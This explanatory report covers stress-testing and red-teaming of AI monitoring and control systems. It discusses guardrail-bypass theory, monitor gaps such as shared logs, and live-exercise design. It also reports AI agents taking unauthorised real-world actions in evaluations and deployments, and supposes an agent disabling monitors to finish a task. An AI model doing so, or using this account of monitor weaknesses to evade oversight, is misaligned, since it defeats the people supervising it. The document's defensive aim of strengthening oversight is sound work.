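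The method doesn't require access to the system's internal state. Lee and colleagues had the aircraft software only as a compiled program that hid this state, so they let the search choose *seeds*, the numbers that start a random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same events, so anyone can replay a failure exactly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives another reason for using seeds with aircraft: the simulator has too many sensor, aircraft and pilot models to control each one explicitly.

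### A test on aircraft

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was meant to replace an older system called TCAS. A failure meant a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| What the search looked for | Encounters searched | Near-collisions found |
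|---|---|---|
| Failure of ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| Failure of ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| Failure of ACAS X where TCAS succeeds | 2,700 | In 28 of 27,000 flight paths, from 10 encounters |
| Failure of TCAS where ACAS X succeeds | 2,700 | In 39 of 27,000 flight paths, from 22 encounters |

These figures are not accident rates, because the two-aircraft encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then made them as hard as it could. In large sets of ordinary simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54 per cent compared with TCAS. The last two rows also favour ACAS X, and they give the developers specific cases where it is weaker. A company could compare an old and a new version of a monitor in this way before switching.

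Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with plain random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving each method the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

Most failures had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first warning but before the pilots had reacted, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one. With three aircraft, the search found cases where each received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and came closer together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, which arises because the software coordinates aircraft in pairs. For a monitoring team, a comparable fault would be two monitors that each leave an alert for the other to handle.

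The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, taking exactly five seconds to respond to the first and three to respond to later ones. The search therefore couldn't find a near-collision caused by a pilot who ignored an instruction. Similarly, a search that used a simulated reviewer with a fixed reading time and perfect judgement would miss failures caused by slow or mistaken reviews. It would be better to let the search vary the reviewer's delay and errors, within limits measured on real reviewers.

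### Red teams of people and programs

A red team depends less on a simulator because it attacks the system itself or a copy of it. Programs can do part of this work. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes research in which one language model writes inputs meant to expose failures in another. It also describes later versions that seek out unfamiliar inputs to widen the range of attacks. Some systems alternate between generating attacks and retraining the target on them. Such programs can make thousands of attempts overnight, but they tend to stay close to the kinds of attack their developers had in mind.

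People are slower, but they can question the boundaries of the test. A person may ask where the two monitors get their records and discover the shared log. People can also combine flaws that look harmless separately, as the government team did with ChatGPT Agent. But habits can also limit what human teams examine. Network specialists, for example, may never look at how reviewers hand over work at the end of a shift.

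| Method | Cost | Attacks it tends to miss | Does it adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault injection | Low | Rare combinations and exact sequences | No |
| Optimisation over a simulator | Mostly the cost of building the simulator | Anything the simulator omits, and attacks whose first steps don't change the score | Yes, if someone reruns it after each change |
| Adaptive stress testing | The same, plus more computing | Anything outside its list of disturbances | Yes, at every step of a run |
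| Red-team program | Low per attempt | Attacks unlike those it was built or trained to produce | Only if it learns from its results |
| Human red team | High | Attacks that need thousands of attempts, or expertise the team lacks | Yes |

The entries are rough judgements, but they suggest an order of work. Random faults and red-team programs can find the easy failures first, so that the human team doesn't spend expensive days on them. The team can then look for what the simulator leaves out and add each omission to it before the next search.

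### What a failed search proves

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of *n* failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at most 3/*n*. After 300 failures this bound is 1 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent. This is the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues credit to Hanley. Their paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule is accurate enough when *n* is above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

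An attack with a low success rate can still be a serious risk if the attacker can make many attempts. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1 per cent, the rate must be no higher than about one in 10,000, and testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to show that it is.

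The attempts also have to be independent. If 1,000 attempts are ten small variations on each of 100 ideas, the real *n* may be closer to 100 and the bound closer to 3 per cent. Testers also have to notice when an attempt succeeds. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment causes none, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for them. If a test's scoring program detects only half of the successful attacks, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

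Above all, the bound applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made. The aircraft study shows why applying it to other kinds could mislead, since random sampling found no near-collisions where tree search found many. The random sampling result was a fair estimate of how rarely random disturbances caused a failure, but it did not measure how often an opponent could cause one by choosing the disturbances.

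A guided search that fails is harder to interpret, because each trial depends on the earlier ones and so the rule of three doesn't apply to them. When a search for near-collisions between aircraft found none, Lee and colleagues considered it uncertain whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Testers can still apply the rule by counting whole searches instead of trials. If 100 separate searches, each from a randomly drawn starting situation, find nothing, then the same search would probably succeed in no more than 3 per cent of such situations, though a better search might succeed in far more.

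### If every discovery leads to a repair

Testing can improve a monitoring system as well as measure it, because the defender can fix the weaknesses it reveals. Majumdar and Chavan calculate how long it takes to find every attack in a model with *N* possible attacks. In each round, every attack that still works has a probability of at least *ε* of being discovered, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The defender permanently blocks each discovered attack by the next round.

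A given attack then survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ, which is at most *Ne*^(−*εt*). To bring this down to a small number *δ*, the defender needs

*t* ≥ ln(*N*/*δ*) / *ε*

rounds, rounded up.

| Possible attacks (*N*) | Chance of discovery per round (*ε*) | Accepted chance that any remains (*δ*) | Rounds |
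|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 991 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,152 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,682 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 9,904 |

Running 991 rounds takes about two years and nine months at one round a day, or six weeks at one an hour if the defender can make repairs that fast.

In the third row, a large number of attacks looks almost harmless only because *ε* stays the same as the number grows. If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of discovery per round, testers must find an average of ten per round when 1,000 attacks are open, and 10,000 when a million are open. If a team can try only one attack per round, chosen at random from *N* open attacks, *ε* is 1/*N*. For 1,000 attacks, the paper's formula then gives an average of about 7,500 rounds to find them all.

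Repairs that cover whole families of attacks help far more than faster testing does. If the 1,000 attacks fall into 100 families of ten, and finding one attack lets the defender fix its whole family, the average drops to about 520 rounds. Defenders therefore gain more from fixing the cause of a failure, such as a permission the agent never needed, than from blocking the exact text that triggered it.

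### Where the assumptions can fail

The mathematics is sound, and the paper's supplement includes versions of the main coverage proofs checked by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The result applies to a real monitoring system only if its four assumptions hold for that system.

The list of possible attacks may keep growing, because every new tool or longer context window gives an agent more possible actions. Majumdar and Chavan prove that even then, the defender will eventually fix any particular attack that testers have a lasting chance of finding. But there may always be some attack that hasn't been fixed yet, and one is enough for an attacker.

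If a repair works only half the time, the chance of both discovering and repairing an attack falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and the number of rounds needed rises from 991 to 1,981. That success rate must apply to the attacks under test, because an average over easy and hard repairs could hide some that never work. Each repair also needs repeated testing, because a monitor based on a language model may catch an attack once and miss it the next time. By the rule of three, about 300 retests without a miss are needed to show that the repaired monitor misses the attack less than 1 per cent of the time.

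Retraining a monitor or raising an alert threshold can reopen old weaknesses. Suppose each repaired attack has a one in 1,000 chance per round of working again, while *ε* remains 0.01. In the long run, about 91 out of every 1,000 attacks will be open. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every update must still block, along with harmless cases that it must let through. Without the harmless cases, a filter that blocked everything would pass. They built a small working version on top of garak, an open-source program for testing language models.

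The hardest assumption to defend is that every attack has at least some chance, *ε*, of being found in each round, because this has to include attacks that nobody has thought of. If no tester ever examines the shared log, the chance of finding an attack there is zero, however many rounds are run. Using several methods helps. Suppose a red-team program runs in 90 per cent of rounds and can't find a certain attack, while a human team works in the other 10 per cent and finds it 5 per cent of the time. The overall chance is then 0.5 per cent per round, which is low but enough for the theorem.

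The chance of finding an attack in each round may also shrink as testers lose interest. If it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the testers are still certain to find the attack eventually. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that they never will. This is because the first series adds up to infinity and the second does not. A red team that keeps working but checks a certain area less and less often could therefore never find a weakness there.

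A company can estimate *ε* for weaknesses it plants in a test copy by counting how often its testers find them, but nobody can measure it directly for weaknesses that are still unknown. The figure of 991 rounds is therefore more useful for planning, and for seeing which assumption would do the most harm if it were wrong, than as a guarantee that the system will be safe after that many rounds. Defenders also learn of some weaknesses only because a real attack succeeded, so harm can come before discovery.

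### Why no fixed set of guardrails is enough

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. According to NIST's summary of his article, some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules, however carefully its developers choose them. He uses the word *guardrails* broadly to include monitoring and logging.

His proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It uses the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs this prompt", applied to prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of that length, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. If a checker could prove it for one of them, a short program could go through all the prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and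 then output that prompt. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, this program only has to store *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits when *n* is a million. For large *n*, the program would be much shorter than *n* bits but would output a prompt that the checker had proved no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any of the prompts.

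The proof shows that any given checker will be unable to establish some facts about forbidden prompts. It does not by itself show that some forbidden prompt must get through, because a guardrail can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that could write it. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, but it would also make the system useless. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states this trade-off more exactly for guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run. It defines dangerous programs as those with a certain kind of behaviour. No algorithm can block all the dangerous programs and only those, and no finite list of banned programs can include them all. For a company that wants its agents to do useful work, the practical conclusion is much the same as Vassilev's.

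Majumdar and Chavan explain why their theorem, which is about guardrails that keep changing, is compatible with Vassilev's result about one fixed set of guardrails facing every possible prompt. Suppose there are infinitely many attacks, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and after *t* rounds the defence stops the first *t*. The defence is incomplete after every round, but each attack is eventually stopped. Attack number 500, for example, is stopped from round 500 onwards. A complete defence is possible only against a limited set of attacks, such as the 1,000 in the earlier example, and the defender must specify which attacks that set contains.

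Real AI systems limit prompt length, so the set of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev extends his argument to this case, and notes that the limits are now so large that nobody could test every text that fits. He therefore recommends searching constantly for new attacks and updating the guardrails against each one. His proof doesn't provide a method for finding the prompts that get through, so updates can still make attackers' search harder. NIST's summary describes the aim as making new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have, and adds that organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

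## How is a live AI monitoring system tested safely?

A simulator can't show whether the reviewer on duty knows who may stop a run, or whether the stop works. A company can learn this only by testing its live monitoring system with its own staff, but the test itself can do damage or leave agents unwatched. In a *live exercise*, testers play the attacker under agreed rules while the company measures what the system catches.

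A cheaper first step is a *tabletop exercise*, in which people talk through an imagined incident without touching any system. In June 2024, CISA ran a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a simulated security incident in an AI system. A tabletop exercise can reveal unclear responsibilities, such as two teams each expecting the other to call the developer, but it can't reveal technical faults such as a broken switch.

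### Scope and success

The company with the four monitors might limit its first exercise to stream 1, which carries 60,000 actions an hour and which A and B can both read. A written scope lists the machines, accounts and hours the testers may use, and what they must leave alone. The company could measure loss by the number of unread actions, as in the model, and by the time from a harmful action to the stop. The exercise can then check the model's assumption that losing A alone leaves no actions unread because B takes over. If the switch to B takes 20 minutes in practice, 20,000 actions go unread.

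Everyone involved should agree before the test on what counts as success. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another also expects investigation and containment. In its example, the security team detects an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account.

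Guidance on AI agents from six agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom suggests checking an agent's current permissions and the clarity of event records before the test. CISA (2026) announced the guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on 1 May 2026. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* lists "privilege creep", the gradual build-up of permissions an agent doesn't need, and obscure event records among the risks it covers. A test scope based on last year's permissions may omit the most dangerous ones, and testers can't measure detection if the event records are too unclear to interpret.

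### The assumed attacker, and who knows about the test

The company next decides what kind of attacker the testers represent. For example, they might act as an insider who knows the layout but not the day's checks and can disable two components. The company should tell the testers whatever that attacker would already know, because otherwise they may spend weeks learning things a former employee could have told them.

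Live tests can take months. In 2023, CISA spent about eight months testing a large federal civilian organisation. Its team first imitated a sophisticated state attacker, and spent three of the eight months on technical collaboration. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of about three months at a critical infrastructure organisation, which had requested the test and agreed the main details with CISA in advance.

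The plan should also cover what happens if the staff catch the testers immediately. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) reports that this happened at one of the two organisations mentioned earlier. CISA's team then switched to an *assumed breach*, in which testers start with the access a successful intruder would have. Without the switch, the exercise would have tested only the outermost defence. The staff intercepted part of the second attack too.

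Reviewers who know about a test will probably read alerts more carefully than usual, so only a few *controllers* should know the timing and hold the list of test actions. The reviewers treat every alert as real until a controller tells them otherwise, because a real attack could happen during the test. The company should also keep any report on the monitor's weaknesses out of folders that its agents can search and out of their training data.

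The Vanguard USA reports that in their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend using independent external auditors and evaluators. External auditors have less reason to flatter the teams they assess. But they need extensive access, so the company also has to protect itself against a dishonest or careless auditor.

### Keeping the test harmless

A test environment that is meant to be isolated may not be. TechRadar describes evaluations by Anthropic in which the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The controllers should therefore test the isolation from inside the environment before the first run and after every change.

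AI systems used as testers need stricter limits than people because they may act outside the scope of a test. The agencies want both humans and AI systems to red-team the controls and the monitors, but they would use AI systems only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that, in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence of how ordinary products behave. It is more relevant to red-teaming, where testers often want the same conditions.

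Every disruption should have a time limit and a tested way to undo it. The company could disable A on the live system for ten minutes, with a temporary monitor outside the exercise ready to read stream 1. It should disable A and B together only on a copy, because doing so on the live system would create the gap it fears. Someone outside the red team must be able to end the exercise at any moment, and it should end automatically if there is a real alert or a customer is affected.

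### Planted events with known answers

To measure detection, testers need to know what the monitoring system should have caught. They can use *planted events*, harmless actions whose correct classification they record in advance, such as a request for an empty decoy file. The agencies also recommend *canaries*, decoys placed where no agent should go. Canaries stay in place after the exercise and can reveal a real agent that has gone out of bounds.

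Suppose the testers plant 200 events and follow each one to the end.

| Stage | Events | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | |
| Recorded | 180 | 90% |
| Raised an alert | 144 | 80% |
| Reviewer judged the alert correctly | 108 | 75% |
| Run stopped within ten minutes | 81 | 75% |

The company stops only about 40 per cent of the runs in time, even though no single stage looks terrible. With 180 of 200 events recorded, the estimated monitored share is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 85 to 93 per cent. The average may also hide a complete gap. If the testers planted only 20 events in one overnight job and all 20 went unrecorded, the company may not be monitoring that job at all.

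Planted events shouldn't overload the reviewers they are meant to test. If reviewers can examine 300 alerts a day, as in the first example, 144 planted alerts would take up almost half of one day's capacity. Spreading them over several weeks avoids this and makes them harder to recognise. Planted events measure detection only for the kinds of behaviour the testers thought of.

A second way to estimate the monitored share is to compare the monitoring system's records with logs that neither the agents nor the monitors write. TechRadar recommends using the receiving systems' logs as independent evidence. If a payment service logged 10,000 calls from agents and the monitoring system has records of 8,500, the monitored share for that service is 85 per cent. In July and August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. They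 estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of the relevant traffic was eligible for monitoring, and reported weaknesses that OpenAI says it has patched.

Tests should measure response time until the run ends. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of an agent's unauthorised action, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually. An exercise that measured only up to the acknowledgement would have recorded 18 minutes and missed almost nine-tenths of the delay.

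### Repair, retest, restart

FedScoop recommends turning each delay or missing piece of information into a specific correction, with a named person responsible for it. The company then has to check that the correction works. The agencies ask for similar checks before an operator restarts agents after an incident. According to the National Law Review, they ask the operator to rebuild the model weights, harness and tools from verified copies, confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work, and show that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

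Replaying an incident is harder with AI agents than with ordinary software because an agent may act differently the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants saw this as a problem for investigations. A company can partly avoid the problem by feeding the recorded actions through the repaired monitor instead of running the agent again. This tests the monitor on identical input, but it does not test the reviewer or the mechanism for stopping the agent, so the company still needs a new live test. That test should include new planted events, since a monitor tuned to recognise the first 200 may detect little else.

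For incidents during a model's training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which must not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Training a model against its own monitor could have both effects.

### The official practices and their critics

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they draw on NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents and its AI centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. Their approach is close to the worst-case reasoning of the infrastructure models. Under the practices, operators should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and should treat all of a monitor's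 input text as a possible attack on the monitor. They should have humans verify the key facts of an incident and cross-check those facts with models from a different family than the model involved, which reduces the chance that the checking models have the same faults.

A co-founder of Mitiga objects in TechRadar that the document neglects the victims. According to the article, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half affected an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belongs to the document's main audience. The document partly answers the objection in its reporting practices, which say developers should notify organisations whose systems were compromised. But a notice may come too late for an organisation to investigate, because many companies keep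 logs for only 90 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. Mitiga has an interest in the argument because it sells security services to potential victims, but the dates support the objection.

Eurasia Review criticizes the lack of a common international record of control failures and near-misses. It calls for reports that state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the incident was contained and its effects, so that developers in one country can use evaluators' findings from another. The practices encourage voluntary reports, but these go to American agencies.

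In the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green objects that the document doesn't mention *legal privilege*, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court. A company that expects its after-action report to be used in a lawsuit may write a less candid one. Green also expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, although they are voluntary. She advises companies to reconcile the evidence they are asked to keep with their privacy obligations before an incident. Participants in NIST's workshop noticed the same conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

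MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its core incident guidance and may add a part on harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The plan has no deadlines.

### When the monitors fail, should the agents stop?

The agencies ask for shutdown policies, but each company has to decide how much to shut down. If monitors A and B fail and the company lets stream 1 continue, 60,000 actions an hour go unseen. If it halts the stream, it loses the work those actions would have done. An attacker who wants to act unnoticed gains nothing from a halt, and an agent that disabled the monitors to finish a task sooner would stop its own work. However, a halt gives an attacker who only wants to disrupt the company what they want.

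The choice can depend on the probability that an attacker caused the outage. Suppose a halt costs the company 60 an hour, and leaving the stream unread costs an average of 5 an hour if the outage is an accident but 300 if it is an attack. The two options cost the same when

5(1 − *q*) + 300*q* = 60

where *q* is the probability of an attack. The company should halt the stream if *q* is above about 19 per cent. Since the first symptoms rarely distinguish an accident from an attack, that will often mean halting first and investigating afterwards.

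The table compares ways to make the choice less painful during an outage of A and B that lasts four hours unless otherwise stated. It assumes that 10,000 of the stream's hourly actions, such as payments and deletions, could do irreversible harm, and that a spare monitor could read 30,000 actions an hour on any stream.

| Response | Actions halted (thousands) | Actions unread at the time (thousands) |
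|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 240 |
| Halt the whole stream | 240 | 0 |
| Halt only the irreversible actions | 40 | 200 |
| Use the spare monitor, halt the rest | 120 | 0 |
| Use the spare monitor on the irreversible actions first, let the rest run | 0 | 120 |
| Halt the whole stream, restore monitoring within one hour | 60 | 0 |

A *partial halt* removes the agents' ability to do sudden, permanent damage. Nagaraj and Lee found this to be the only remedy for such damage in their model. The remaining actions can be reviewed later if the records survive the attack. The company has to decide in advance which actions to block and which can wait for review. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Saul (2026), who manages incident response for customers of Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to work out beforehand what they could isolate without breaking production, and the consequences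 of doing nothing. One method is to withdraw a permission, such as the right to make payments, from every agent on the stream. The workshop participants also favoured containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. Japan AISI would judge AI systems by whether responders can observe and contain them, and a company needs both abilities to halt one part instead of everything.

*Spare capacity* also reduces the worst-case loss. With nothing hardened, adding the spare monitor cuts the loss from the most damaging attack on two components from 60 to 30. Hardening A instead would cut it only to 50. An attacker who can disable three components can take out A, B and the spare, which brings the loss back to 60, but without the spare, disabling three components would cause a loss of 90. These figures assume that the spare monitor doesn't depend on the same log as A and B, and that someone has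 practised switching to it.

A shorter *recovery time* reduces the damage from each outage but doesn't prevent the next one. If an attacker can strike again an hour after every recovery, a stream that takes four hours to restore is down 80 per cent of the time. Restoring it in one hour still leaves it down 50 per cent of the time, so the company also has to fix the weakness. Skipping the checks before restart would shorten the first outage but make another more likely.

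### Paying for discovery, repair, both or neither

Live exercises help find weaknesses before an attacker does, while faster recovery limits the damage from weaknesses an attacker finds first. The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper compares investing in each. Their earlier theorem assumed that testing continued, and here they ask how much testing is worth doing.

In the model, a defender and an attacker race to find the same vulnerability. The defender would find and close it at a rate *m*, so that the average wait is 1/*m*. If the attacker gets there first, the system is compromised until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/*μ* on average. The defender chooses both rates in advance, and the attacker sees them and chooses an amount of effort *a*. With *r* as the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort,

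probability of compromise = *ra* / (*ra* + *m*)

The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time that the system stays compromised and pays *c* for each unit of effort. The first small amount of effort brings in *vr*/(*mμ*) per unit, and later effort brings in less. So the attacker doesn't start at all if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*

This is the condition for *deterrence*. The defender can reach it by finding weaknesses faster, repairing them faster, or both. Below that level, the attacker's best choice of effort leads to

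probability of compromise = 1 − √(*mμc* / *vr*)

Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the model with existing discovery and repair rates of 1 each, *v* = 4, *r* = 1 and *c* = 1. The probability of compromise is then 50 per cent. The defender loses 8 per unit of time compromised, so the expected loss is 4. The next table uses these values to show the best policy at several prices for raising each rate by 1. Total cost is the investment plus the remaining expected loss.

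| Price of discovery | Price of repair | Best investment | Probability of compromise | Total cost | Cost of full deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Neither | 50% | 4.00 | 8.33 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Discovery only | 33% | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 2 | Repair only | 36% | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both | 33% | 3.03 | 3.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Both, enough to deter | 0% | 1.59 | 1.59 |

In the fourth row, removing the attacker's incentive completely would cost the defender 3.43, but accepting a one-in-three chance of compromise lowers the total cost to 3.03. With these values, full deterrence is worthwhile only if discovery costs no more than 1 or repair no more than 0.25. The defender should spend nothing extra if discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6. A larger loss from compromise would justify spending more on deterrence.

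When attacks cost the attacker less, the best policy shifts towards repair. If the attacker's effort costs an eighth as much and the other prices stay as in the last row, the best policy spends nothing on extra discovery and raises the repair rate to 2.4. Compared with a defender who can invest only in discovery, this reduces the expected time compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 and the total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. If effort costs a quarter as much, the option to invest in repair cuts the expected time compromised from 0.58 to 0.25 but leaves the probability of compromise at 58 per cent, so a company that counted only successful attacks would see no benefit.

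These figures are illustrative, and the model covers attacks on AI systems in general, so it should be applied to monitors with care. It assumes that losses grow the longer a compromise lasts. That fits a monitor that misses activity for days, but faster repair won't reverse a payment made in the first second. The model also assumes that automated and human testing are interchangeable, and that a company will spend on whichever finds weaknesses more cheaply. A company that followed this literally might never pay for a person to check whether A and B share a log.

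Deterrence may be the hardest part to achieve against AI agents. Each time the effort an attempt takes halves, the product of the two rates needed to deter an attacker doubles. For an agent that can try again with almost no effort, no affordable budget may be enough.

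## Is there evidence that these methods improve security?

Most of the results so far come from calculations, simulations or laboratory games. Security games also have a long history of practical use. Police at Los Angeles airport, the US Federal Air Marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers in Africa and Asia have used software based on them. Their experience shows that organisations will follow random schedules for years, and that a model can partly predict where poachers set traps. None of the main evaluations measured whether attacks or losses fell as a result.

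### Los Angeles airport

The airport police began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) in August 2007. It sets when and where police put up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and when dog teams patrol its eight terminals. The software solves a Stackelberg game against several types of attacker, then draws each schedule at random. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues collected the evidence that ARMOR works in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010). Some of them had helped to develop the software.

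Much of that evidence comes from calculations. If attackers behave as the model assumes, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protect the airport better than six teams that choose terminals at random with equal odds. Multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four left the best schedule unchanged with one or three checkpoints and barely changed it with two. But Taylor and colleagues warn that other changes to the payoffs could alter the schedule completely. The calculations use ARMOR's assumptions about the attacker, so they can't test whether those assumptions are right.

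A comparison of security before and after ARMOR mixes the effects of several changes. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and followed a fixed sequence that an observer could learn. Afterwards they ran several, moved them during the day, and had a larger budget. In January 2009, officers at the checkpoints found guns in seven stops and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. They give no figures for a month without ARMOR, and nobody knows how many guns got through.

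The rest of the evidence is mostly expert judgement. The assistant chief of the airport police told Congress that the airport had become safer, partly because of ARMOR. A review by Israeli transport security experts called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. Officers could override ARMOR's schedules but chose not to. An experienced officer would probably notice an absurd schedule, but could not tell from experience whether a checkpoint deters one attack in ten or none. Laboratory players also did worse against ARMOR's schedules than against schedules that gave every option equal odds, though in the later experiments described above, plans that allowed for human mistakes usually did even better.

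### Air marshals and ports

CREATE, a security research centre at the University of Southern California, says that ARMOR was the basis for two more programs. IRIS schedules air marshals on international flights, and PROTECT schedules Coast Guard patrols. According to CREATE (2025), all three organisations use versions of ARMOR.

The public evidence on IRIS is mainly an economic estimate by Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*. The estimate comes from a simulation that uses some operating data, not from a controlled test. They assume that attackers are rational, so they can value a relative improvement in security without knowing how secure flights were to begin with. They acknowledge large uncertainties about how much the risk fell.

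Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model* recounts that the Coast Guard came to PROTECT after its Atlantic staff searched the literature for ways to randomise patrols. PROTECT replaced ARMOR's perfectly rational attacker with a quantal response model. In 2012 its developers, Shieh, An and colleagues, compared its schedules with human-written ones and had a team of mock attackers assess the defences. The evidence for PROTECT includes simulation, a before-and-after comparison and expert judgement. But the before-and-after comparison covered only the patrols, and making patrols less predictable is likely, but not certain, to improve security.

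### Wildlife protection

The best field experiment comes from PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), which uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares, then plans routes for rangers. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested the predictions in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had seldom visited, grouped them by predicted risk, and asked rangers to patrol them without telling them which group each area was in. If the predictions were worthless, rangers should have found poaching about equally often in each group.

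| Trial | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Uganda, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Cambodia, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Cambodia, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None found |

The figures are the number of patrolled squares, each one kilometre across, in which rangers found signs of poaching. The differences are statistically significant for the two Ugandan trials together and for each Cambodian trial. The difference in the first Ugandan trial alone could easily be due to chance.

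The Ugandan rangers also searched harder where the predicted risk was high, covering about 5 kilometres per square there and just over 2 in the medium-risk areas. Per 100 kilometres, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk squares, 10.4 medium-risk squares and 5.2 low-risk squares. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because a square counts only once however long the rangers search it. Still, the extra effort may explain much of the gap between high and medium risk. In Cambodia, rangers put similar effort into all three groups, so those trials are stronger evidence.

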